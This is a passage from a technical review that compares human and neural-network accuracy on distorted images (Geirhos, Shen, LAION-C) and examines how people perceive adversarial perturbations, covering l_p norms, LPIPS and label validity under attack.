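A model that loses 20 points of accuracy under heavy blur is less robust than people only if people lose fewer than 20. The five trained labellers who kept their accuracy on ImageNetV2 looked at undistorted photographs without time pressure, so their results do not show how well people handle blur or noise. Four other studies tested people and models on the same kinds of distorted images. People did clearly better in 2018, and some models had caught up by 2021, but the studies from 2024 and 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

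### The forced-choice method

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues designed the experiment that the later studies adapted. People can't pick from ImageNet's 1,000 categories in a second or two, and most would call a German shepherd a dog. They therefore grouped some of the ImageNet categories into 16 everyday ones: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven and truck. Participants have to choose one of the 16 even if they are unsure, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

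One trial lasts 2.2 seconds:

1. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds (ms).
2. The picture appears for 200 ms.
3. A pattern of random noise replaces it for 200 ms.
4. Sixteen icons appear for 1,500 ms, and the participant clicks on one. A missing answer counts as wrong, which happened in about 1.9% of trials.

The display is short because the networks process a picture in a single pass from input to output. The brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and the short display and the noise pattern limit this feedback. The results therefore measure what people recognise at a glance, and they may recognise more with more time.

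A network trained on ImageNet has to give its answer in the same 16 categories. Write $K_c$ for the set of ImageNet categories that belong to everyday category $c$, and $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the network gives to ImageNet category $k$. The network's answer is the everyday category with the highest total:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{k \in K_c} p_k(x)$$

ImageNet categories outside the 16 groups do not count. In the 2025 study, Li and colleagues take the average over $K_c$ instead of the sum, because some groups contain many more ImageNet categories than others. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.4% to each of 100 dog breeds and 15% to each of two kinds of elephant. The sums are 40% for dog and 30% for elephant, so the answer is "dog". The averages are 0.4% and 15%, so the answer is "elephant". The choice of rule can therefore change a network's score on the same pictures.

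### The 2018 experiments

Geirhos and colleagues ran 12 experiments with three to six participants each, 82,880 trials in all. They tested the same distortions on three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet.

| Result | Distortions |
|---|---|
| People and networks about equal | Greyscale, opposite colours |
| People slightly ahead | Low contrast, phase noise, power equalisation |
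| People far ahead | Uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation, three kinds of "eidolon" |

High-pass filtering keeps only fine detail. Phase noise and power equalisation alter the repeating patterns that make up a picture, and eidolon distortion scrambles the picture's structure by shifting parts out of place.

The networks' answers also became strongly biased toward certain categories as the distortion increased. Under heavy uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle", while people still spread their answers roughly evenly across the 16 categories.

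The human lead is unlikely to come from a test that favoured people. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on the undistorted versions. People had one small advantage in half of the experiments, where they saw the whole 256 by 256 pixel image and the networks saw only the central 224 by 224 pixels. The small number of participants is a more serious limitation, especially since one of them, a co-author of the paper, took part in all but the eidolon experiments. But the gaps on noise and blur were so large that the participants would have to be very untypical for the outcome to be reversed.

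These were ordinary networks that had not trained on the distortions. Networks trained on a distortion were more accurate than people on it, but this advantage did not carry over to other distortions, as the section on the causes of failure explains.

### The 2021 experiments: 17 datasets and 52 models

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, asked whether newer models had closed the gap. They reused the pictures from the 12 earlier experiments, cropped so that people and models saw exactly the same pixels, and collected new answers. They also added five datasets without graded severities:

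- sketches;
- pictures reduced to their edges;
- black silhouettes;
- photographs repainted in the style of a painting;
- "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory, where each picture was again shown for 200 ms. According to the appendix of *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, they first took an eyesight test and practised on 320 undistorted pictures. Several people saw each picture, so individual mistakes can be compared as well as accuracy.

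Two of the 52 models, ViT-L and Noisy Student, were more accurate than people on average across the 17 datasets. ViT-L is a vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another) trained on 14 million images. Noisy Student was well ahead of people, and CLIP was slightly less accurate than people.

The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 datasets, including uniform noise, low contrast, rotation and the eidolons, where people had led in 2018. People still led on sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict pictures and blur. The average weights all 17 datasets equally, so the overall result depends on which datasets are included. People might have come first on a benchmark with more drawings and fewer kinds of graded distortion.

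A model can also match people's average accuracy without having trouble with the same distortions. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compute an accuracy difference. With $a_{d,c}(h)$ for the accuracy of person $h$ on dataset $d$ at severity $c$, and $a_{d,c}(m)$ for the accuracy of model $m$, it is

$$A(m) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{|H_d|} \sum_{h \in H_d} \frac{1}{|C_d|} \sum_{c \in C_d} \left(a_{d,c}(h) - a_{d,c}(m)\right)^2$$

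where $D$ is the set of datasets, $H_d$ the people who saw dataset $d$, and $C_d$ its severities. Suppose a person scores 90% under light noise and 50% under heavy noise, and a model scores 70% under both. Their average accuracies are equal, but the accuracy difference is 0.04 instead of zero. By this measure CLIP was closest to people, while Noisy Student, the most accurate model, came only eighth. Part of Noisy Student's distance from people comes from being better than they are.

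The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did much better than those trained on ImageNet alone. Vision transformers were also more accurate than convolutional networks trained on the same data. Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, made little difference. Networks trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, were more accurate on noisy and low-contrast images, but supervised networks did just as well when trained with SimCLR's image alterations.

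Strong adversarial training made networks worse on these distortions. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50 trained with $\ell_2$ limits from 0 (no attack) to 5. The versions with limits of 0.5 and 1 ranked slightly above the one with no attack by average accuracy, and those with limits of 3 and 5 ranked below it. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore raise robust accuracy but lower accuracy on large changes that no attacker chose, as it did for the CIFAR-10 networks in fog.

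CLIP's result was harder to explain. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels chosen by CLIP was no more robust than an ordinary one, so better labels are probably not the reason. Another ResNet-50, trained on captioned images using CLIP's method, did very badly, so the method alone is not enough.

Two features of the experiment favour the models. Twelve of the datasets use photographs from ImageNet's training set, and most of the models had been trained on the undistorted versions. This could account for part of a narrow lead by the models, though it mattered less in 2018, when the networks were less accurate than people. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that people might score higher if they saw each image for more than 200 ms.

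### Severity measured by visible change

Shen and colleagues argued in 2024 that fixed severity levels give a biased comparison. The same increase in brightness can hide the object in a picture that is already bright and reveal it in a dark one. They measured the effect on each picture with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's information a viewer can still extract from the altered version:

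$$\text{VIF}(x, x') = \frac{\text{information a viewer can extract from } x'}{\text{information a viewer can extract from } x}$$

VIF breaks both pictures down into coarse and fine patterns and treats the corruption as a weakening of these patterns plus added noise. It represents the limits of human eyesight as a further layer of noise. The visual change is then

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\; 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x'))$$

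Visual change runs from 0 for an untouched picture to 1 when no visual information is left. In one example, barely visible frost has a visual change of 0.005, and two heavier versions have 0.71 and 0.96. If an alteration improves the picture, visual information fidelity (VIF) can exceed 1, and the visual change is then set to 0. The measure suits noise, blur and colour changes but not rotation or other geometric changes.

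Shen and colleagues then checked how much of this scale ImageNet-C covers. They divided the scale into about 40 equal steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. For their own test sets, they chose the corruption strength at random for each of 50,000 pictures.

| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
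| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise includes almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5, and this affects the ranking of models. NoisyMix and a newer version of it are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but the newer version is ahead over the full range. SIN is more accurate than SIN_IN_IN, another network from research on training with stylised pictures, on ImageNet-C but less accurate over the full range. The new test sets also have gaps for shot and impulse noise, where random settings rarely produce a small visual change. Shen and colleagues fill these gaps by fitting a smooth curve to the available points, so the results for light noise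 of these two types depend partly on the fit.

On Mechanical Turk, 7,718 people saw pictures for 200 ms each, followed by noise, and chose from the 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals, an average of about 16 per person. Shen and colleagues kept only participants who passed a qualification test and checks for careless answers.

#### The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index

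Let $s^h(v)$ be people's accuracy at visual change $v$, and $s^m(v)$ the model's. The area under each curve is the average accuracy over the whole scale. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) compares the area by which people lead with the whole area under the human curve:

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}, \qquad A^h = \int_0^1 s^h(v)\,dv, \qquad A^{h>m} = \int_0^1 \max\left(0,\; s^h(v) - s^m(v)\right) dv$$

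If the area under the human curve is 0.80, and the area between the two curves where people are more accurate than the model is 0.12, the index is 1 − 0.12/0.80, or 0.85. An index of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average person at every level of visual change.

A second index, the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI), is the area by which the model leads, divided by the area under the model's curve. If the model in the example leads by an area of 0.02 elsewhere on the scale, the area under its curve is 0.80 − 0.12 + 0.02, or 0.70, and its MRSI is 0.02/0.70, or about 0.03.

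A model's lead over people does not raise its HMRI. Suppose another model trails people by an area of 0.01 under light noise and leads by 0.10 under heavy noise. Its average accuracy is 89%, compared with 80% for people, but its HMRI is 0.9875, so it has not "matched" people in the sense Shen and colleagues use.

#### Results over the full range

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested (21 by their count, though their list names 19) matches human accuracy over the full range. Under Gaussian noise, the best three were the largest version of DINOv2, the vision transformer DeiT-B and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt. All three were more accurate than people when the visual change exceeded 0.85, where people could hardly make anything out, but less accurate over at least part of the rest of the range. People's lead was largest for blur, on which they had also been more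 accurate than models in 2018 and 2021.

The best models did better on prediction consistency, the share of pictures that get the same answer before and after corruption, whether or not the answer is right. Under Gaussian noise, the same three models were at least as consistent as people over the whole range.

Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise affected people almost identically, as did five kinds of blur. Models varied more in their responses to the different kinds of noise and blur. Under heavy noise, for example, models were more accurate when it was uniform than when it was Gaussian. Researchers can therefore save money by using human results for one kind of noise in place of results for another, but they need to test models on each kind separately.

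Shen and colleagues easily reduced some of the gap by retraining a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures whose corruption severity varied continuously. This raised its HMRI from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur and from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost. Training and testing used the same corruptions, so these gains are not evidence that the model resists unfamiliar ones better.

### LAION-C: artificial distortions for web-scale models

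Li and colleagues wanted distortions that were absent from the training data of web-scale models. They give three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions no longer meet this requirement. A search of LAION-400M, an open collection of web images, quickly found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. Models also did uniformly well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new test, LAION-C. Finally, they computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of two image collections differ inside a neural network. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

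The search shows that such pictures exist on the web, but not how common they are. The models' accuracy is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues set the highest severities so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. A test designed this way will be hard whether or not its distortions are familiar. The distance measure doesn't depend on accuracy and supports the claim more directly.

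LAION-C has six distortions with five severities each:

| Distortion | What it does | From severity 1 to severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | 4 × 4 to 28 × 28 tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
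| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | Changes of 50 to changes of 150–255 |

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set and fall into 16 categories, some of which, such as fish, fruit and tool, differ from the earlier ones. With 273 photographs per category, the full set has 131,040 distorted pictures.

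Nineteen students took part in the laboratory experiment. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. Each judged 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 judgments. They could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The practice pictures had different distortions, so participants could not get used to the test distortions in advance.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models but used many of them only in selected analyses. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities. The best model is the most accurate of the 18 for which they list full results.

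| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The overall figure for models comes from a single network, a version of EVA, a very large vision transformer. Half of the 18 models scored higher overall than the average person, but a ResNet-50 scored only 19.9%.

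The models' lead comes almost entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best models and the best people are about equally accurate. Each person seems to have judged about 300 pictures per distortion, which gives a sampling error of roughly three points, so none of the differences on those three is clearly more than chance. At the highest severity of vertical lines, people are more accurate than every model.

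Stickers and shapes cover more than 60% of the object even at severity 1, and more than 90% at severity 5. Li and colleagues suspect that models classify these images using what remains of the background, such as water around a boat. This cue still leads to the correct answer, but it would be less useful for recognising a boat on a trailer.

They also suggest that some models were trained on something similar. The two EVA models, which lead the ranking, learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The figures for stickers support this, since two BEiT models that trained in a similar way also do well (43.8% and 34.6%), but the figures for geometric shapes do not, since the BEiT models score under 12%. If the suggestion is right, a distortion can be absent from the training photographs and still resemble the training task.

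Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, which accept both text and images, on part of the dataset. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average human score but below the best one. Both versions date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the multimodal models of 2026.

#### The fine-tuning check

Low accuracy on a distortion could mean that the models are weak or that the picture no longer shows enough to identify the object. To find out which, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied.

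| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The pictures therefore still contain much more usable information than people, or models not trained on these distortions, extract. For vertical lines at the highest severity, training raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%. The figures for shapes and stickers are less certain, because a second table, which lists results by severity, implies quite different accuracies before training, about 12% and 45%. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably relies on cues that people would not use, and they advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

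### Why the two newest studies disagree

Shen and colleagues conclude that the human lead is larger than earlier research suggested, while Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Shen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Display time | 200 ms | 2.5 seconds |
| Participants | 7,718 online | 19 in a laboratory |
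| Answers per person | About 16 | 600 |
| Human score | Average person | Mainly the best person |
| Distortions | 14, mostly noise, blur and colour changes | 6 artificial ones |
| Severity | Full range of visible change | Five levels |
| Models | About 20 | 58 |

The first four differences should all have helped people in the LAION-C experiment, who had more than twelve times as long to look at each picture and plenty of practice at the task. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues prefer laboratories because there they can control the timing, the screen, the viewing distance and the participants' attention, which are uncertain online. Shen and colleagues prefer large online samples because they give a more representative average. If online conditions lowered people's scores, the true human lead in Shen and colleagues' study would be larger. The best person is also harder for a model to beat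 than the average person. None of this can explain why people did worse against the models in LAION-C, so the cause must be the scoring, the models or the distortions.

Scoring explains part of the difference in results. Under the HMRI, a model falls short of people if they are more accurate on any stretch of the scale, whereas Li and colleagues compare accuracies at each level and on average. A model like the one in the earlier example, slightly behind people under light noise and far ahead under heavy noise, would fall short on the HMRI but come out ahead in Li and colleagues' comparison.

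Selection also favours the models, because Li and colleagues compared the best of up to 58 models with the best of 19 people, and a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional performer. Each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each was the best of only about six. The overall human figure of 55.2% is the average of these six best scores, not any one person's result. Selection could easily decide a close comparison, such as the one on glitched pictures, but it is unlikely to account for the models' whole lead. The leading EVA model, a single network, beats this combined human score by 12 points and the average person by 20.

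The two studies tested very different models. At least eight of the models that Shen and colleagues list are versions of ResNet-50, and their CLIP is fairly small, while Li and colleagues included much larger networks. Both studies found that people do far better than ordinary ResNet-50s. The 2021 results also suggest that the choice of models matters. The best models in that study beat people under uniform noise, but no model that Shen and colleagues tested matched people over the full range of that noise. Shen and colleagues did not test Noisy Student, the strongest model in the 2021 study.

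The choice of test pictures can reverse the result of a comparison between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who cropped or shrank photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. The "recognition gap" is the drop in recognition rate between the last readable version and the next one, so a fall from 90% of people to 20% is a gap of 0.7. On these pictures, the average gap was 0.71 for people and only 0.14 for machine vision programs, which seemed to show that people depend on precise details that machines do not use. When later researchers chose the pictures by a machine's answers instead, the machine had the larger gap.

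LAION-C's distortions were selected too. Li and colleagues started from a larger pool and kept those that were hard enough for models and varied in difficulty for people. Choosing distortions that models find hard should have favoured people, as it did with ImageNet-A, so this does not explain the models' lead. But people do badly on three of the final six, because the object is mostly covered or its brightness changes from square to square. None of the six is blur, the only distortion on which people led in all three earlier studies. LAION-C therefore doesn't show whether its leading models have caught up with people on blur, and Shen and colleagues did not test those models.

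## How people see adversarial images

Those experiments used the same distorted pictures to test people and models, but an adversarial evaluation usually tests only the model on the altered picture. Evaluators compare the model's output with the label of the original photograph because they assume that the change is too small to matter to people.

That assumption contains three claims: that people cannot see the change, that the original label is still correct, and that the change does not affect people's answers. Some of these claims can fail while others hold. A viewer may notice faint speckles on a picture of a horse but still be sure it shows a horse. A different change may make most people call the horse a dog. A third may make people slightly more inclined to answer "dog", though nearly all of them still answer "horse". The first claim does imply the second, because a picture that nobody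 can tell apart from the original must have the same correct label.

### Whether people notice the change

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of an attack with an $\ell_p$ norm. None of the 27 gave evidence that the norm matches what people see, and half used it because earlier papers had done so. If some norm matched human perception, every photograph would have a threshold $r$, and people would notice a change $\delta$ exactly when $\|\delta\|_p \ge r$.

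Sen and colleagues prepared ten patterns of change for each of three photographs, which showed a panda, a macaw and a cat. Two patterns came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3. The other eight, ranging in extent from a single colour value to the whole picture, raised dark values and lowered bright ones by the same number of levels. Participants on Mechanical Turk strengthened a pattern step by step with an arrow key and stopped when the picture first looked different. They could return to the original at any time. The analysis covers only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

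A pattern that changes $s$ numbers by $a$ levels each has the size

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(s \cdot a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two patterns that change equally many numbers should therefore become visible at the same $a$, whatever the value of $p$, but visibility also depended on where the changes were and which colours they affected. Participants noticed a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes at a median of 37 levels, and a change to 288 red values scattered over the picture at a median of 62. On the panda, they noticed a change to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels at 31 levels, and a change to the red values of 288 scattered pixels at 57.5.

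Tested individually, the two common norms also fail to match what people notice. On the cat, a change became visible at 35 levels in a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels and at 12 levels in a square of 101 by 101 pixels, although the $\ell_\infty$ norm depends only on the number of levels. On the macaw, participants noticed the PGD pattern at an $\ell_2$ size of about 1,049, but an even change to the whole picture only at about 4,402. These sizes correspond to root mean squares of 2.0 and 8.5 levels over the picture's 268,203 numbers, so people were about four times as sensitive to the attack as to the even change.

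Three alternatives to the $\ell_p$ norms did not match human perception either, including SSIM, the structural similarity measure that Kar and colleagues used to align their severity levels. The $\ell_3$ norm came closest, but the size at which people noticed a change still varied considerably from pattern to pattern. The ranking of the measures is uncertain because the study used only three photographs. The failure of the $\ell_p$ norms is more certain, because one clear counterexample refutes a claim about all photographs.

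Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a task in which the change is harder to spot. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for 250 ms and a second picture for another second, and then said whether the two were the same. Each pair consisted of an ImageNet photograph and an adversarial version of it, made by attacking a network trained to resist that attack. The experiment covered seven attacks at three strengths, with 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs. The table gives the share of judgments that were "different" for four of the attacks:

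| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, limits of 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $\ell_2$, limits of 600, 1,200 and 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| StAdv, which shifts parts of the picture | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv, which changes colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the lowest figures in the table are close to the rate for unchanged images. A change at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255, which RobustBench uses for ImageNet, is therefore nearly invisible under these conditions, while people often see a change of 8/255. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, so the 39% figure may not apply there.

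Sen and colleagues' participants noticed an attack with an average change of about 2 levels, which seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' 11% at a limit of 4, but the two studies showed the pictures differently. Sen and colleagues let participants switch back and forth between the two pictures, while Laidlaw and colleagues' participants had to remember the first one across a blank screen. The attacked networks also differed. Whether a change is visible depends on how people look at it, so a single limit for invisibility would have to specify the viewing conditions.

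### A shift of one pixel

An $\ell_p$ norm measures the difference between two pictures by comparing only pixels at the same position. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that moving a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any $\ell_p$ norm.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels might show a pale pole running from top to bottom, with a brightness of 200, against a dark sky with a brightness of 20. Shifting the image one pixel to the right darkens the column at the pole's left edge and lightens the column just beyond its right edge. That changes 448 pixels, or 1,344 color values, by 180 levels each. The other pixels don't change, because each is replaced by one of the same brightness.

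| Change | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that changes every number by 4 levels | 4 | 1,552 |
| A shift of one pixel | 180 | 6,599 |

The shift's $\ell_\infty$ size is 45 times the usual limit for ImageNet, and its $\ell_2$ size is more than four times that of the strongest noise allowed under that limit. Yet the pole has moved by less than half a percent of the picture's width, and a viewer who sees the two versions one after the other would probably not notice.

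### LPIPS: comparing pictures inside a network

LPIPS, which Becker and colleagues used to measure the strength of corruptions, compares features such as edges and textures instead of single pixels. The version that Laidlaw and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Pass both pictures through a trained network and record the output of several layers. At each position in the picture, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects.
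2. Rescale every list to a length of 1, so that only the mix of features counts and not their overall strength.
3. At each position, compute the squared distance between the two pictures' lists, and average these over the layer.
4. Add up the averages from all the layers and take the square root.

With $\hat{g}_l^{ij}(x)$ for the rescaled list at position $(i, j)$ of layer $l$, and $w_l$ and $h_l$ for the layer's width and height, the distance is

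$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_l \frac{1}{w_l h_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\|\hat{g}_l^{ij}(x) - \hat{g}_l^{ij}(x')\right\|_2^2}$$

Suppose a network has one layer with two positions and two features. At the first position, the lists are (3, 4) for one picture and (6, 8) for the other. Both become (0.6, 0.8) after rescaling, so this position adds nothing to the distance. At the second position, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared distance between them is 2. The LPIPS distance is the average over the two positions, which is 1.

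The original version of LPIPS gives each feature a weight learned from human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out and still found a correlation of 0.94 between an attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, and the share of people who noticed the attack. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS tracked the human answers better than the $\ell_2$ norm did.

The correlation is between averages, so it shows that LPIPS can be used to rank kinds of attack by visibility, but not to predict whether people will notice the change to a particular photograph. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their strongest attack, which keeps within an LPIPS limit, as imperceptible, but at the strength they used to test classifiers, people judged 27% of its pairs different, more than twice as many as for the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 4/255.

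Sen and colleagues found that distances inside a network match human perception poorly. However, they measured distance only in the last internal layer of Inception V3, the network that their two attacks targeted. An attack on a network is likely to move that layer's output far, even if people see little change. Consistent with this, people noticed the PGD pattern on the macaw at a distance of 13.6 and scattered red values at 1.8. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using LPIPS, which combines several layers, and computing it with AlexNet while attacking ResNet-50s.

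### Whether the correct label survives

A visible change to an image doesn't invalidate robust accuracy as long as the original label still fits. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that AutoAttack sometimes changes what a picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this on their own CIFAR-10 network, which leads the leaderboard with a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

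#### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues first asked how far larger networks and more training images could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss, which combines performance on clean and attacked pictures. For $N$ parameters and $D$ synthetic images of ideal quality, the formula is

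$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the largest network and dataset in the experiment, the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, which gives an accuracy of about 75%. The first two terms shrink slowly as $N$ and $D$ grow, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. If $N$ and $D$ could grow without limit, only the 0.48 would remain and the predicted accuracy would be 89.8%, so Bartoldson and colleagues put the ceiling near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

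The ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond the data. A second fitted formula has a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. The formulas also describe only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a higher ceiling.

#### Human answers on the pictures that fooled the network

To find out where the remaining error comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures (out of 10,000) that their network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled all the altered versions without time pressure and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a multimodal model, also labelled the altered versions.

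On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, while GPT-4 got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else. The other invalid pictures were too unclear to recognise.

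| Correct answers counted | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| The network's | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| The network's, plus the average person's on the pictures that fooled it | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The figure of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that did not fool the network. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test this, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

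A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target for this test. If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that people see a dog, a classifier that matches human perception will answer "dog", and the evaluators will count this as a mistake. Such a classifier could score at most 92.7% on these pictures, because it would fail on all 727 invalid ones.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and a different rule for validity would give a different number of invalid pictures. Some of the pictures were also hard to classify even before they were altered. The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions than on the clean ones, which implies roughly 300 to 400 mistakes each on the clean versions and about 950 on the altered ones. The attack therefore doesn't explain around a third of the human error, and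 the close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence.

The best network is still well behind people, by about 17 points rather than the 26 implied by a target of 100%. But the attack targeted only the network, so the gap looks larger than it would if people had been targeted too.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark. Their list of 727 such pictures would favour their own network, because it contains only pictures that this network gets wrong. Suppose another network labels the same number of pictures correctly under attack, 7,371 out of 10,000, including 300 of the 727. After the removal, it would score 7,071 out of 9,273, or 76.3%, while the original network would score 79.5%. A fair list would have to draw on attacks against many networks.

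### When a model keeps a label that no longer fits

The same problem can make a robust network wrong without lowering its score. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter a picture's true label but not the model's answer. They call the resulting pictures invariance-based adversarial examples, and the usual kind sensitivity-based.

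The conflict between the two follows from the definition of robustness. Write $h(x)$ for the label that people give to picture $x$, and suppose that a picture $x'$ lies within the limit $\varepsilon$ of $x$ but people label it differently. If a model $f$ labels $x$ correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within the limit, then

$$f(x') = f(x) = h(x) \ne h(x')$$

so the model is wrong about $x'$. Certification would in this case prove that the model makes a mistake.

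Tramèr and colleagues produced invariance-based adversarial images, in which the correct class changes but the model's answer does not, for leading adversarially trained and certified networks. Human labellers confirmed that the class had changed. The researchers also found that defences against sensitivity-based attacks make a model less accurate on invariance-based ones. Standard evaluations cannot reveal this because they count every changed answer within the perturbation limit as a failure and every unchanged answer as a success.

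A classifier may keep its answer after a small change makes people see a different object. One explanation is that the training data contain features that predict the label and survive larger changes than the label does. Suppose every cat in a training set lies on a red sofa and every dog stands on grass. A small change to the animal's face might turn the cat into a dog for a human viewer, but the sofa would still be red. A model that relies on the sofa would be very robust on this dataset, and would therefore still answer "cat".

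### Whether adversarial changes influence people's answers

PGD needs the gradient of the loss, which nobody can compute for a person. Researchers instead make pictures that fool networks and test whether they also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used attacks that transfer well between networks, including to networks whose design and parameters the attacker does not know. They also matched the first stage of processing in their models to that of human vision. The pictures influenced the answers of people who had limited time to look.

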